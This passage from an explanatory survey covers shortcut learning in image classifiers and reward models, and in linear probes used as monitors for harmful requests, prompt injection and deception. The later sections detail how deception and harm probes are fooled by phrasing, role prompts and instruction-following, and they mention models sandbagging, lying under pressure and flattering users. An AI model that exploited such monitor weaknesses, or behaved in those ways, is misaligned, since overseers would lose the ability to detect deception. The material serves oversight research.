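Removing one shortcut can make some pictures harder to classify, even if the model relies no more on the remaining shortcut. In Alavi's linear model, the intended feature and the shortcuts each add to or subtract from the score for the correct answer. As an invented example, suppose the bird adds 2, the background adds or subtracts 3, and a watermark adds or subtracts 2. If the background is misleading but the watermark is helpful, the total is 2 − 3 + 2 = +1 and the answer is right. Without the watermark, the total is 2 − 3 = −1 and the answer is wrong, although the background's weight has not changed. In the worst case, where both cues are misleading, removing the watermark raises the total from −3 to −1.

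Alavi's experiments with bird photographs fit this account. Randomising the watermark in training lowered accuracy from 91.9 to 86.2 percent on pictures where only the background was misleading. Randomising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3 to 93.5 percent on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Worst-group accuracy still rose from 66.5 percent to 85.8 with the watermark randomised, 93.4 with the background randomised and 98.2 with both. The drops that Li and colleagues measured may therefore have occurred because the removed shortcut no longer helped the model classify correctly, because the model relied more on the other shortcut, or both. Separating these explanations would require measuring how far the score moves when only the remaining shortcut changes.

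*MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for transformers, suggests that adding a weak shortcut may make a model rely less on a strong one. All these measurements cover only shortcuts already listed. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that removing known shortcuts can lead a model to exploit unknown ones, which the usual tests would miss because they check only for the shortcuts that developers set out to remove.

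## Surface cues in reward models

A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train a language model. If the scores depend on a proxy feature, such as length or another surface cue, training pushes the language model to produce more of it. Researchers have found several such features with the methods they use on image classifiers, and they can remove some of them with little loss of accuracy. It is less clear whether removing them improves the language model.

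### Training on pairs of answers

A reward model R gives each answer to a prompt x a single number. It learns from pairs of answers in which people, or another model, have marked the better one. Training assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(winner preferred) = σ(R(x, winner) − R(x, loser))

Here σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50 percent and a difference of 2 gives 88 percent. Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average of −log P over all the pairs.

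Developers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's output layer with a linear reward head, R = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations at the end of the answer. The last step is therefore a weighted sum, as in the two-number network from the first section.

The formula doesn't include helpfulness. Suppose people chose the longer answer in 70 percent of the pairs. A model that scored answers only by length, always giving the longer one 0.85 points more, would cut the average loss from 0.69 to 0.61. A reward model can learn other cues in the same way. A rater who can't check a fact may favour an answer that sounds confident, agrees with the user or has neat headings.

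Developers use the finished reward model in several ways. In best-of-N selection, a language model writes N answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, the scores guide changes to the weights of the language model being trained, which researchers call the policy. A reward model can also label new pairs of answers for a further round of training.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example of format outweighing correctness. Two answers explain why leaves change colour in autumn, a short, plain one that is correct and a long one full of bold text that invents an autumn hormone. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the correct one −3.0468. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to only a 50.4 percent chance that the false answer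 is better, but best-of-N selection would still have kept it over the correct one.

### Length and hedging in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for several such cues. Four were at or near the top of RewardBench2, a standard benchmark, and the fifth was an older model built on the text encoder DeBERTa.

To test the effect of length, they used school maths problems, because a solution can grow longer without becoming less correct. A language model attempted each problem 100 times, and the researchers picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The language model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would prefer the correct solution equally often at either length.

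They then looked for a direction in the activations that corresponds to verbosity:

p = (average h for verbose solutions) − (average h for concise solutions), scaled to length 1

The verbosity direction is a difference of means. Pahde and colleagues found that such directions are closer to a concept's true direction than a classifier's weights are. Fein and colleagues removed the verbosity direction by projection just before the reward head. With a linear head, this edit subtracts from the score the head's weight on verbosity (w·p) times the amount of verbosity in the answer (h·p). No later layer can restore what the edit removes, although other directions in h may still carry some information about length.

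The table shows how often, in percent, each model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise, before edit | Concise, after | Verbose, before edit | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
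| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model's accuracy was at chance when the correct and incorrect solutions were equally long. It scored 84 percent when the correct solution was longer, but only because it favored length, and the edit returned its accuracy to chance. The four newer models were biased toward shorter solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for length, and the models often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one. The edit recovered most of the lost accuracy in three of them but hardly helped Skywork-Llama-8B.

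These results confirm that the scores relied on the direction, but "length" may be too broad a name for it. The verbose solutions were deliberately padded, so the direction may represent padding, or the style of the rewriting model. The four newer models penalise long-winded maths solutions, but on the more varied answers in RewardBench2 their scores rose with length, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47.

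To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. They reasoned that a competent reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a direct wrong one. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by up to 30.6 in one model. Even when an answer was wrong, the models mostly scored the direct version higher than the hedged one.

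Removing the hedging direction reduced the average penalty to about zero, but it also weakened a preference the researchers wanted to keep. Before the edit, when the newer models could identify the correct answer, they scored the direct version above the hedged one 85 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and dataset. After the edit, they did so 56 to 77 percent of the time.

A related test added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured how well the confidence level the reward model preferred correlated with correctness. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, presumably because that model's response to confidence already carried useful information. Removing only half of each direction avoided this drop.

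The models also favoured answers in certain positions in a list. In the DeBERTa model, projection reduced the standard deviation of multiple-choice maths accuracy across positions from 27.7 to 4.3 points. The changes were smaller in the newer models. For Skywork-Llama-8B, projection made essentially no difference on multiple-choice questions, but when the options were listed in a sentence, it narrowed the gap in maths accuracy between the first and last positions from 24.3 to 19.1 points.

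The edits reduced general accuracy only slightly. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent, both after the length edit alone and after all the edits together. Among the newer models, the length edit lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 points. In a best-of-64 test on maths problems, the length edit brought the correlation between score and length close to zero, but average accuracy rose only from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, and almost all of the gain came from the DeBERTa model.

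### Agreement and model style

Fein and colleagues classify length, uncertainty and position as biases that a linear edit can reduce, and sycophancy and model style as biases that resist such an edit. To test sycophancy, they took questions that the reward model had answered correctly and added a sentence to the prompt in which the user suggests an answer. When that answer was wrong, the models favored it in 24 to 63 percent of cases.

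Removing a direction for agreement had mixed effects on how often models sided with wrong users, and it usually reduced useful agreement too. On a general-knowledge test, AllenAI-Llama-8B sided with a wrong user 36 percent of the time after the edit, down from 50 percent. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, it sided with a user who was right only 37 percent of the time, down from 83 percent. On maths problems, the edit made the model side with wrong users more often.

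In most of the models, a linear classifier could barely distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, which suggests why the edit fails. Agreement is a simple cue, but sycophancy is agreement when the user is wrong. A more precise direction for agreement would not help separate the two, because the network would have to represent whether the user is right.

The evidence about style is weaker. The researchers measured how much each answer resembled a language model's writing by comparing its probability under that model with its probability under a panel of others. The reward models' scores correlated with these measures at about 0.1 on average, and at 0.18 to 0.37 for resemblance to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Answers that resemble a capable model's writing may be better, so the correlation does not establish that the reward models rely on style. It is also unclear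 whether removing style requires more than a linear edit, because in four of the five reward models, removing a single direction left a classifier almost unable to detect it.

### Sparse autoencoders on reward models

A sparse autoencoder might reveal cues that nobody has named. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained one with 16,384 features on reward models for safety. They ranked the features by how differently they responded to chosen and rejected answers:

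s = (H₊ − H₋) / (H₊ + H₋ + C)

H₊ is a feature's total activation over the chosen answers, H₋ is its total activation over the rejected answers, and C stops rare features from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, and the team kept 32. The highest-ranked feature responded to harmful, explicit or discriminatory content.

Shi and colleagues tested the features by using them to select training pairs. They reversed the labels of a few pairs in which the chosen answer looked safest, then trained a new reward model. Its safety score was substantially lower, while its score on ordinary chat was nearly unchanged. Discarding the pairs that looked least safe raised the safety score. These results show that the features identify influential training data, but not that the original reward model relied on them. Testing that would require changing the features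 and measuring the effect on the model's scores. The filtering step also discards features that separate chosen from rejected answers but are unrelated to safety, which are the features an auditor looking for shortcuts would want.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited the features. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same words, one formatted in Markdown (a simple markup for headings, lists and bold text) and one plain. They identified features that responded more to the Markdown version by a consistent amount, and set the top ten to zero. On the hard part of the RM-Bench benchmark, where the worse answer has the better formatting, accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models. Overall performance held steady.

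The edit changed the rankings in the expected direction, which is good evidence that the models relied on formatting. It is less precise evidence of which features were responsible, because the method replaces a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and reconstruction alone shifted the scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points in the layers used. Sun and colleagues found the formatting features mainly in layers 1 to 3, but they searched only the first ten layers. Their autoencoders came from the underlying language model and worked badly on the reward models' later layers.

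Shinoda and colleagues, who examined single neurons, also found signals for length, bold text and three other cues mainly in early layers. They replaced the activations of under 2 percent of neurons with typical values and report that this avoids the usual trade-off, in which a correction helps on some pairs and hurts on others. But the edit had very little effect on the reward models, so little trade-off would be expected. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, it raised FsfairX's accuracy from 77.9 to 78.0 percent, whereas subtracting points for length raised it to 85.1 percent. On pairs where the better answer was longer, the length penalty lowered accuracy by 1.7 points and the neuron edit did not lower it.

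*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) looks for features behind a different failure, in which a small change in wording reverses the model's preference. The researchers made such changes in three ways: altering the most influential words until the preference flipped, adding stock phrases, and inserting a trigger word into the prompts of reward models trained to respond to it. In one example, they paired the correct date for the signing of the Declaration of Independence with a warning that the response may be misleading, and the wrong date with a statement that the response is helpful and safe.

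A classifier detected the flipped pairs much better from sparse features than from raw activations. Suppressing the features that the altered texts activated most, or learning a correction from all the features, substantially reduced wrong preferences and largely preserved performance elsewhere. The suppression result suggests that these features influenced the scores. The learned correction is weaker evidence, since it could repair the output without identifying the cause. Some of the changes may not preserve meaning, because a false warning makes an answer worse for a reader who believes it.

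The largest gains come from a method in which the cues are specified in advance. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse network in which specific features had to represent length, confidence, sycophancy and other attributes. They then edited only the reward head, using projection to reduce its weight along the direction associated with an attribute. They set the strength of each edit to keep the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference data within a fixed limit. Across five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, 18.0 points on a set of human comparisons where style conflicts with the preferred answer, and 6.9 points on a third benchmark. Even after the 18-point gain, average accuracy on the human comparisons was only about 51 percent, which is close to chance.

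*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) presents a way to find unnamed cues without looking inside the network. A language model proposes surface patterns as short executable tests, such as whether a text contains a certain word, and statistical checks keep those that predict the label. To test two classifiers that judge whether one sentence contradicts another, the researchers edited each pattern out of the text. One classifier relied on nine of ten patterns, the other on six. They also found patterns in the RewardBench2 preference data, but a particular reward model may not rely on them, just as the second classifier did not rely on four of the ten.

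### A length penalty with side effects

These studies mostly judge an edit by the reward model's accuracy on fixed pairs of answers. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, examined what happens to a language model trained on the corrected scores. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with one of the Skywork reward models from the earlier study, using

corrected reward = R − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

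where tokens are the words and word fragments that the model processes. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each.

| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third row gives the chance that a random correct answer has higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is uninformative. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, and sycophancy showed no statistically significant change. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the changes.

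Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. On their account, once length was no longer rewarded, training pushed the model towards confidence, another cue that the reward model favours. Their experiment is stronger evidence for the drop in accuracy than for this explanation, since confidence rose by only 0.04 while trivia accuracy fell by more than a quarter. Some of the loss may have been overcorrection, with shorter answers leaving less room to work out a fact. One could separate the two effects by also removing the reward for confidence and measuring how much accuracy returns.

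This resembles the image experiments in which removing one shortcut seemed to increase reliance on another, but the mechanism differs. Here the language model changes because it is now trained to maximize a different score, even if the reward model's weight on confidence stays the same.

### Why an audit of the reward model can miss it

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can escape every test that uses only a fixed collection of audit texts. The proof starts from a standard result about reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from the original language model. If π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, then after ideal training the probability is proportional to

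π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Training therefore raises the probability of high-scoring answers in proportion to how often the original model already gave them, so the result depends on which features go together in that model's answers.

To illustrate the problem with two features, suppose the reward is length + confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the original model's average, and β = 1. A developer then removes the length term. If the features follow a normal distribution, their averages after training are Σc, where c lists the reward's weights and Σ is the features' covariance matrix in the original model's answers.

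In language model A, length and confidence are uncorrelated. In model B their correlation is −0.5, because longer answers contain more hedges.

| Language model | Length and confidence, original reward | Length and confidence, edited reward | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 and 1.0 | 0.0 and 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and 1.0 | +0.5 |

In model A, the edit removes the pressure for length and does not change confidence. In model B, the reward for length had been keeping confidence low, so the edit doubles confidence. An auditor who runs the reward model on a fixed set of texts gets identical results in both cases, because the texts and the reward model are the same. Even if the auditor knew the true quality of every text, they would still lack information about the language model's own answers.

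Accuracy can be a third feature, representing what the developers really want. Removing the reward for length raises accuracy if the original language model's longer answers tend to be less accurate, and lowers it if they tend to be more accurate. Combining these two cases with the two for confidence gives four outcomes: a clean success, a success with a side effect, a substitution and an overcorrection. The published proof constructs four original language models that produce these outcomes with the same reward model, edit and audit data.

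Accuracy on pairs also doesn't detect changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged, but it has the same effect on training as halving β. An edit that shrinks or stretches the scores can therefore change the trained model.

The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also assumes that the audit texts stay fixed while the language model varies. If the auditor drew the texts from the language model itself, the correlation in model B would be visible before training. Common benchmarks for reward models don't draw their texts this way, and Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which training with the highest-scoring reward model on the benchmark produced the weakest language model.

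### Testing the trained model

The proposed remedy is to test the language model as well as the reward model. A developer would train it once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, then compare true quality and every other suspected cue. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements distinguish the four outcomes, which follows almost directly from how they define them. In practice, they recommend:

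- running best-of-N selection or a short period of reinforcement learning with the corrected reward model;
- tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy in the resulting answers;
- reporting how much the correction changed the scale of the scores;
- repeating the test with at least two language models from different families.

In a survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases, none reported enough to establish a clean success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Another twelve reported that true quality rose in the language model's answers, but did not track the other cues needed to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen did not measure the effect on the true quality of those answers. The standard is new and strict, so these results mean that most of the successes are unproven, not that most of the methods failed.

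Two of the five failures came from the team's own tests. One involved the projection method of Fein and colleagues, some of whom worked on both papers, though the method still improved results for four of the five reward models. The other involved a 2025 method that estimates the average relationship between score and length over all prompts and subtracts it. On a set of open-ended prompts, this method cut the overall correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among 64 answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation was 0.116, slightly higher than before the correction. The correlation within a prompt is the relevant one for best-of-N selection, which compares answers to one prompt. On maths problems, the method lowered one reward model's best-of-64 accuracy by 3.6 points.

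Liu and colleagues come closer to the recommended test. They trained two language models with an edited reward model and had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the answers. Unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy fell, with no clear loss of quality. They used the reward model that had improved most on the human comparisons, so the benefit may be smaller for other reward models. The drop in sycophancy seems to conflict with the finding that sycophancy resists linear edits, unless the language models also became less willing to agree with users who were right. Testing them with both correct and incorrect user suggestions could settle this.

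Even a full set of such measurements covers only the cues on the list. Lamparth and colleagues found a link between length and flattery that a developer might not expect. They analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who described a conflict in which other readers had judged them at fault. Responses that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery, although they detected no such effect in their training experiment.

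### When length is part of quality

Length and helpfulness are harder to separate than the texture and shape of a cat in an image. An answer may be longer because it covers more, which can make it better, but also because it hedges or repeats itself. A correction that removes the whole effect of length therefore removes some of the effect of quality too. Image classification has a milder version of this problem, since texture is a legitimate cue for telling dog breeds apart, but the breed of each dog is not in dispute.

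Fein and colleagues require only that extra words not lead a reward model to score a wrong answer above a right one. This is narrower than requiring the model to ignore length, and it avoids part of the difficulty. It works for maths problems, but they acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure for open-ended questions, which have no answer key.

The people who supply the training labels may want different things on such questions. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which a rule that favours neutral answers over informative ones matched 58 percent of the relevant human choices in one dataset and 41 percent in another. In a second study, three psychiatrists used a shared scoring guide to rate the same responses about mental health. The reliability of their ratings was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 means full agreement. Based on interviews, the study attributed consistent differences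 between them to incompatible clinical frameworks rather than careless rating. An auditor can calculate how strongly a reward model's score depends on length, but when raters disagree in this way, their ratings don't establish how strong that dependence should be.

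## Surface cues in detectors of harmful requests and deception

Developers also use linear probes as monitors, to flag harmful requests or deceptive answers while a language model is running. Training a probe takes a few hundred labelled examples, and running it takes little compute. But a probe is a trained classifier, so it can learn a shortcut too. It may respond to phrasing that happened to go with harmful requests in its training examples, even if the model encodes harmfulness itself.

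### AUC and thresholds

A probe gives each prompt a score. Researchers usually summarise its performance by the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC):

AUC = (harmful–harmless pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher) / (all harmful–harmless pairs)

AUROC is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means harmless prompts usually score higher than harmful ones.

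Suppose two harmful prompts score 5 and 3, and two harmless ones score 4 and 2. The harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. To block requests, a developer also needs a threshold. A threshold of 2.5 blocks both harmful prompts and one harmless prompt. If every score is 3 points lower on a new dataset, the AUC is still 0.75, but the same threshold doesn't block any of the prompts.

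### Probes that learned the phrasing

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open-weight models. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from one of two collections of harmful questions. On held-out prompts from the same sources, the probes were more than 98 percent accurate. On two new collections of harmful prompts, they flagged 0 to 43 percent as harmful, while still labelling 79 to 95 percent of new harmless prompts correctly.

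The probes were thus classifying nearly every prompt as harmless. They may have lost the ability to rank prompts by harmfulness, or all the scores may have shifted relative to the threshold, as in the example above. Accuracy alone cannot show which explanation is right.

The team's controlled tests are more informative. GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones and kept the grammar, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The correct label for these "cleaned" prompts is "harmless". GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts, changing the style of instruction but keeping their meaning. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent.

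| Model | Source of prompts | Original | Cleaned | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6 | 24.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5 | 36.5 | 100.0 |

The probes flagged most of the cleaned prompts as harmful but stopped doing so when the phrasing changed, which is good evidence that they relied on phrasing. Some of the effect may instead come from odd wording in the cleaned prompts. GPT-4o was told to choose replacements that resembled the original words, and one example in its instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". Paraphrasing would also have removed such oddities.

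To test whether the probes responded to trigger words, Wang and colleagues used the harmless half of XSTest, which includes prompts such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of these prompts. On the original datasets, a simple classifier based on word counts did nearly as well as the probes. That result shows only that words were enough to separate the classes, not that the probes relied on them. But probes on the models' first layer, where little processing has taken place, already reached 94 to 98 percent.

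When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96 percent of the time. The researchers conclude that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. But they used prompts from the original datasets, where the wording also indicates the answer. Asking about the cleaned prompts would have been a stricter test.

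The probes could fit the training data by detecting either harmfulness or phrasing, because all the harmful prompts came from one collection and all the harmless ones from another. The COVID-19 X-rays were split by source in the same way.

### Alarming words in both classes

XSTest also contains harmful prompts with the same alarming words, such as a question about killing a person. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on both the harmless and harmful prompts and tested them on types of prompt excluded from training. The AUC was between 0.878 and 0.931 across four models, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier, so the probes evidently detected more than individual words.

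Much of the advantage disappeared on a second set, OR-Bench, which other researchers wrote by a different method. There the probes' AUC was between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier's was 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged:

- 59 to 81 percent of the harmful prompts;
- 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful;
- 0 to 3 percent of ordinary instructions.

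OR-Bench takes its labels from its own moderation process, so some of the apparent false alarms may be debatable cases. Separately, a threshold that caught 90 percent of XSTest's harmful prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of OR-Bench's, although the ranking there was still better than chance. A similar threshold problem may explain part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues found.

Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after developers train a new model from the old one. Each original model had two successors, one trained for chat and one trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model. The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC on XSTest changed by no more than 0.027. The probes also still flagged harmless prompts that sound harmful, including 38 to 68 percent of them on the successors trained on reasoning.

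### Same topic, different purpose

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) collected 450 pairs of requests with a shared topic and similar framing, but with a harmful action in one and legitimate work in the other. For example, an intruder may want to deploy a malicious program that a security team wants to analyse. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed them by hand.

Probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had an AUC of at least 0.996 on ordinary test prompts, but only 0.701 to 0.860 on the main set of 70 pairs. With thresholds meant to catch about 95 percent of harmful requests, the probes caught 94 to 100 percent of them but also blocked 69 to 99 percent of the legitimate requests.

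The harmful request still outscored its own partner in 83 to 93 percent of pairs. If the scores 5 and 4 from the earlier example belong to one pair and 3 and 2 to another, both pairs are in the right order, but no threshold separates all the harmful requests from all the harmless ones. Topic seems to move the score more than purpose does. Even when Schwarz chose new thresholds using the matched pairs, the average error rate was 23 to 33 percent.

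Training on matched pairs recovered the distinction in all three models tested, so the activations contained usable information about it. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) supports this. It matched harmful and harmless prompts for wording and sentence structure, and probes could still separate them, with an AUC of 1.00 in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts came from handwritten templates filled with different actions, so this was an easier task than telling an intruder's request from a defender's.

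Schwarz also found few false alarms on XSTest, while Wang and colleagues found many. Both trained probes on similar data, but they used different kinds of probe and set the thresholds differently. A false-alarm rate therefore depends on the probe and the threshold as well as the test set.

Matched examples also help with prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to an AI agent in a web page or document the agent will read. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that text length and position in the conversation were enough for an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, without using the model. When they added harmless look-alikes and the same conversations without the injection to the probe's training data, false alarms on look-alikes fell from 92–98 percent to 3–16 percent across six models. With a threshold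 set on normal traffic, the new probe still caught a median of 95 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications absent from the training data, false alarms stayed low, but detection depended on the model and the threshold.

### Harmfulness and refusal

A probe can also detect a model's response instead of the property that ought to cause it. Models usually refuse harmful requests, so a probe trained to detect harm may detect an approaching refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for harmfulness and refusal at different places in the prompt: the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which follows markers that the chat format adds.

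The models wrongly answered some harmful requests and refused some harmless ones. At the end of the instruction, the activations for the answered harmful requests were closer to those for other harmful requests, and those for the refused harmless requests were closer to those for other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations were closer to those for requests that had received the same response. Where a developer reads the activations may therefore determine whether a probe learns to detect harmfulness or refusal.

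To test the directions causally, the team added each direction to the activations for harmless requests and asked the model whether each request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

Commenting on the team's post about the work, a reader questioned what counted as refusal in this test, since "No" was also the correct answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mostly makes the model produce words associated with refusal. The result shows that the harmfulness direction has a separate effect, but it is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement, because a push towards "No" would produce the same answer.

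*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a follow-up, supports the separation but finds the causal effect less consistent. In one model, the two directions were about 81 degrees apart (cosine 0.16). Adding the harmfulness direction reversed 33 percent of answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B it reversed 23 percent at first, but none in a stricter test that controlled the size of the change and included a random direction for comparison. Refusal seemed to depend on harmfulness in two of the four models, broader moral content in another, and one or the other in the fourth.

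### One probe for many kinds of deception

Deception probes have a similar problem with the instructions used to produce their training examples. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from a method that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. The method places the same factual statement after two different prompts, which tell the model to pretend to be either honest or deceptive. The probe learns to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations during the statement. The method excludes the last five tokens so that the probe cannot simply detect whether the statement is true.

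The team wrote 57 other pairs of prompts, some aimed at particular kinds of deception such as concealment or lying under pressure. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets with the model Gemma 2 9B.

| Probe | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default prompt pair | 0.689 | – |
| Best single pair for all datasets | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best pair for each dataset | 0.797 | +0.108 |

A single probe gained little because different datasets needed different prompt pairs. On questions where the model faced pressure to lie, the default probe's AUC was 0.374, which is worse than guessing. A prompt pair about dishonesty under pressure raised it to 0.697. For deliberate underperformance on tests, a pair about concealment worked best. On a game where the model was told to lie, the default probe already scored 0.984.

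The gain of 0.108 is an upper estimate, because the researchers chose each winning probe using the same dataset on which they reported its score. Some of the gain is real, however. When they chose a probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it came first again 45 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent by chance. On artificial datasets where the kind of deception was known in advance, the matching probe outperformed the default in 12 of 16 cases.

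Across 2,000 probes, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, compared with 2.5 percent for the choice of factual statements. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive. But the honest and deceptive examples contained the same statements, so a probe could not have used the statements to distinguish them. Only the prompts differed, so a probe could learn anything about the prompts that affects the activations, including the role they assign. The default probe often flagged fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model told to play a company spokesperson and protect the company's reputation.

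### True answers that break instructions

That last error would make sense if the probe responded to whether an answer fitted the instructions. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested this with the closest counterpart so far to cue-conflict images. They made datasets in which truth and a suspected shortcut point in opposite directions:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
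- **Persona belief:** the model plays a character who privately believes something false but has no instruction to say it.
- **Compliance:** the true answer breaks a formatting rule and the false one follows it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the two answers are "(13)" and "[11]".

They also had models play characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the first version of this test, the character's prompt preceded only the false answers, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, the same prompt preceded both true and false answers. The table gives the AUC for ranking true answers above false ones in Llama 3.3 70B.

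| What the probe learned from | Character, false answers only | Character, all answers | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Role-play scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Follow-up question, "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
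| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Natarajan and colleagues started from the method in the second row. On the compliance test, every earlier probe in the table ranked the false but obedient answer higher in most comparisons. One further probe reached an AUC of 0.956 on that test but scored zero on persona belief.

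The new probe's training data included questions where the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly, so the true answer was disobedient and unlikely. Its perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests are therefore unsurprising. Its result on the character test is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters. More shortcuts probably remain. In a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three conflict tests but scored 0.171 when the same character prompt preceded every answer.

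von Klinski and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant. A probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs fails by this definition, but it might be suitable for a developer who wants to know whether the model is staying in character.

Good transfer between topics does not rule out such shortcuts. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The paper acknowledges that the lies shared a template, which the probe may have learned to detect instead of dishonesty.

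### Choosing directions that transfer

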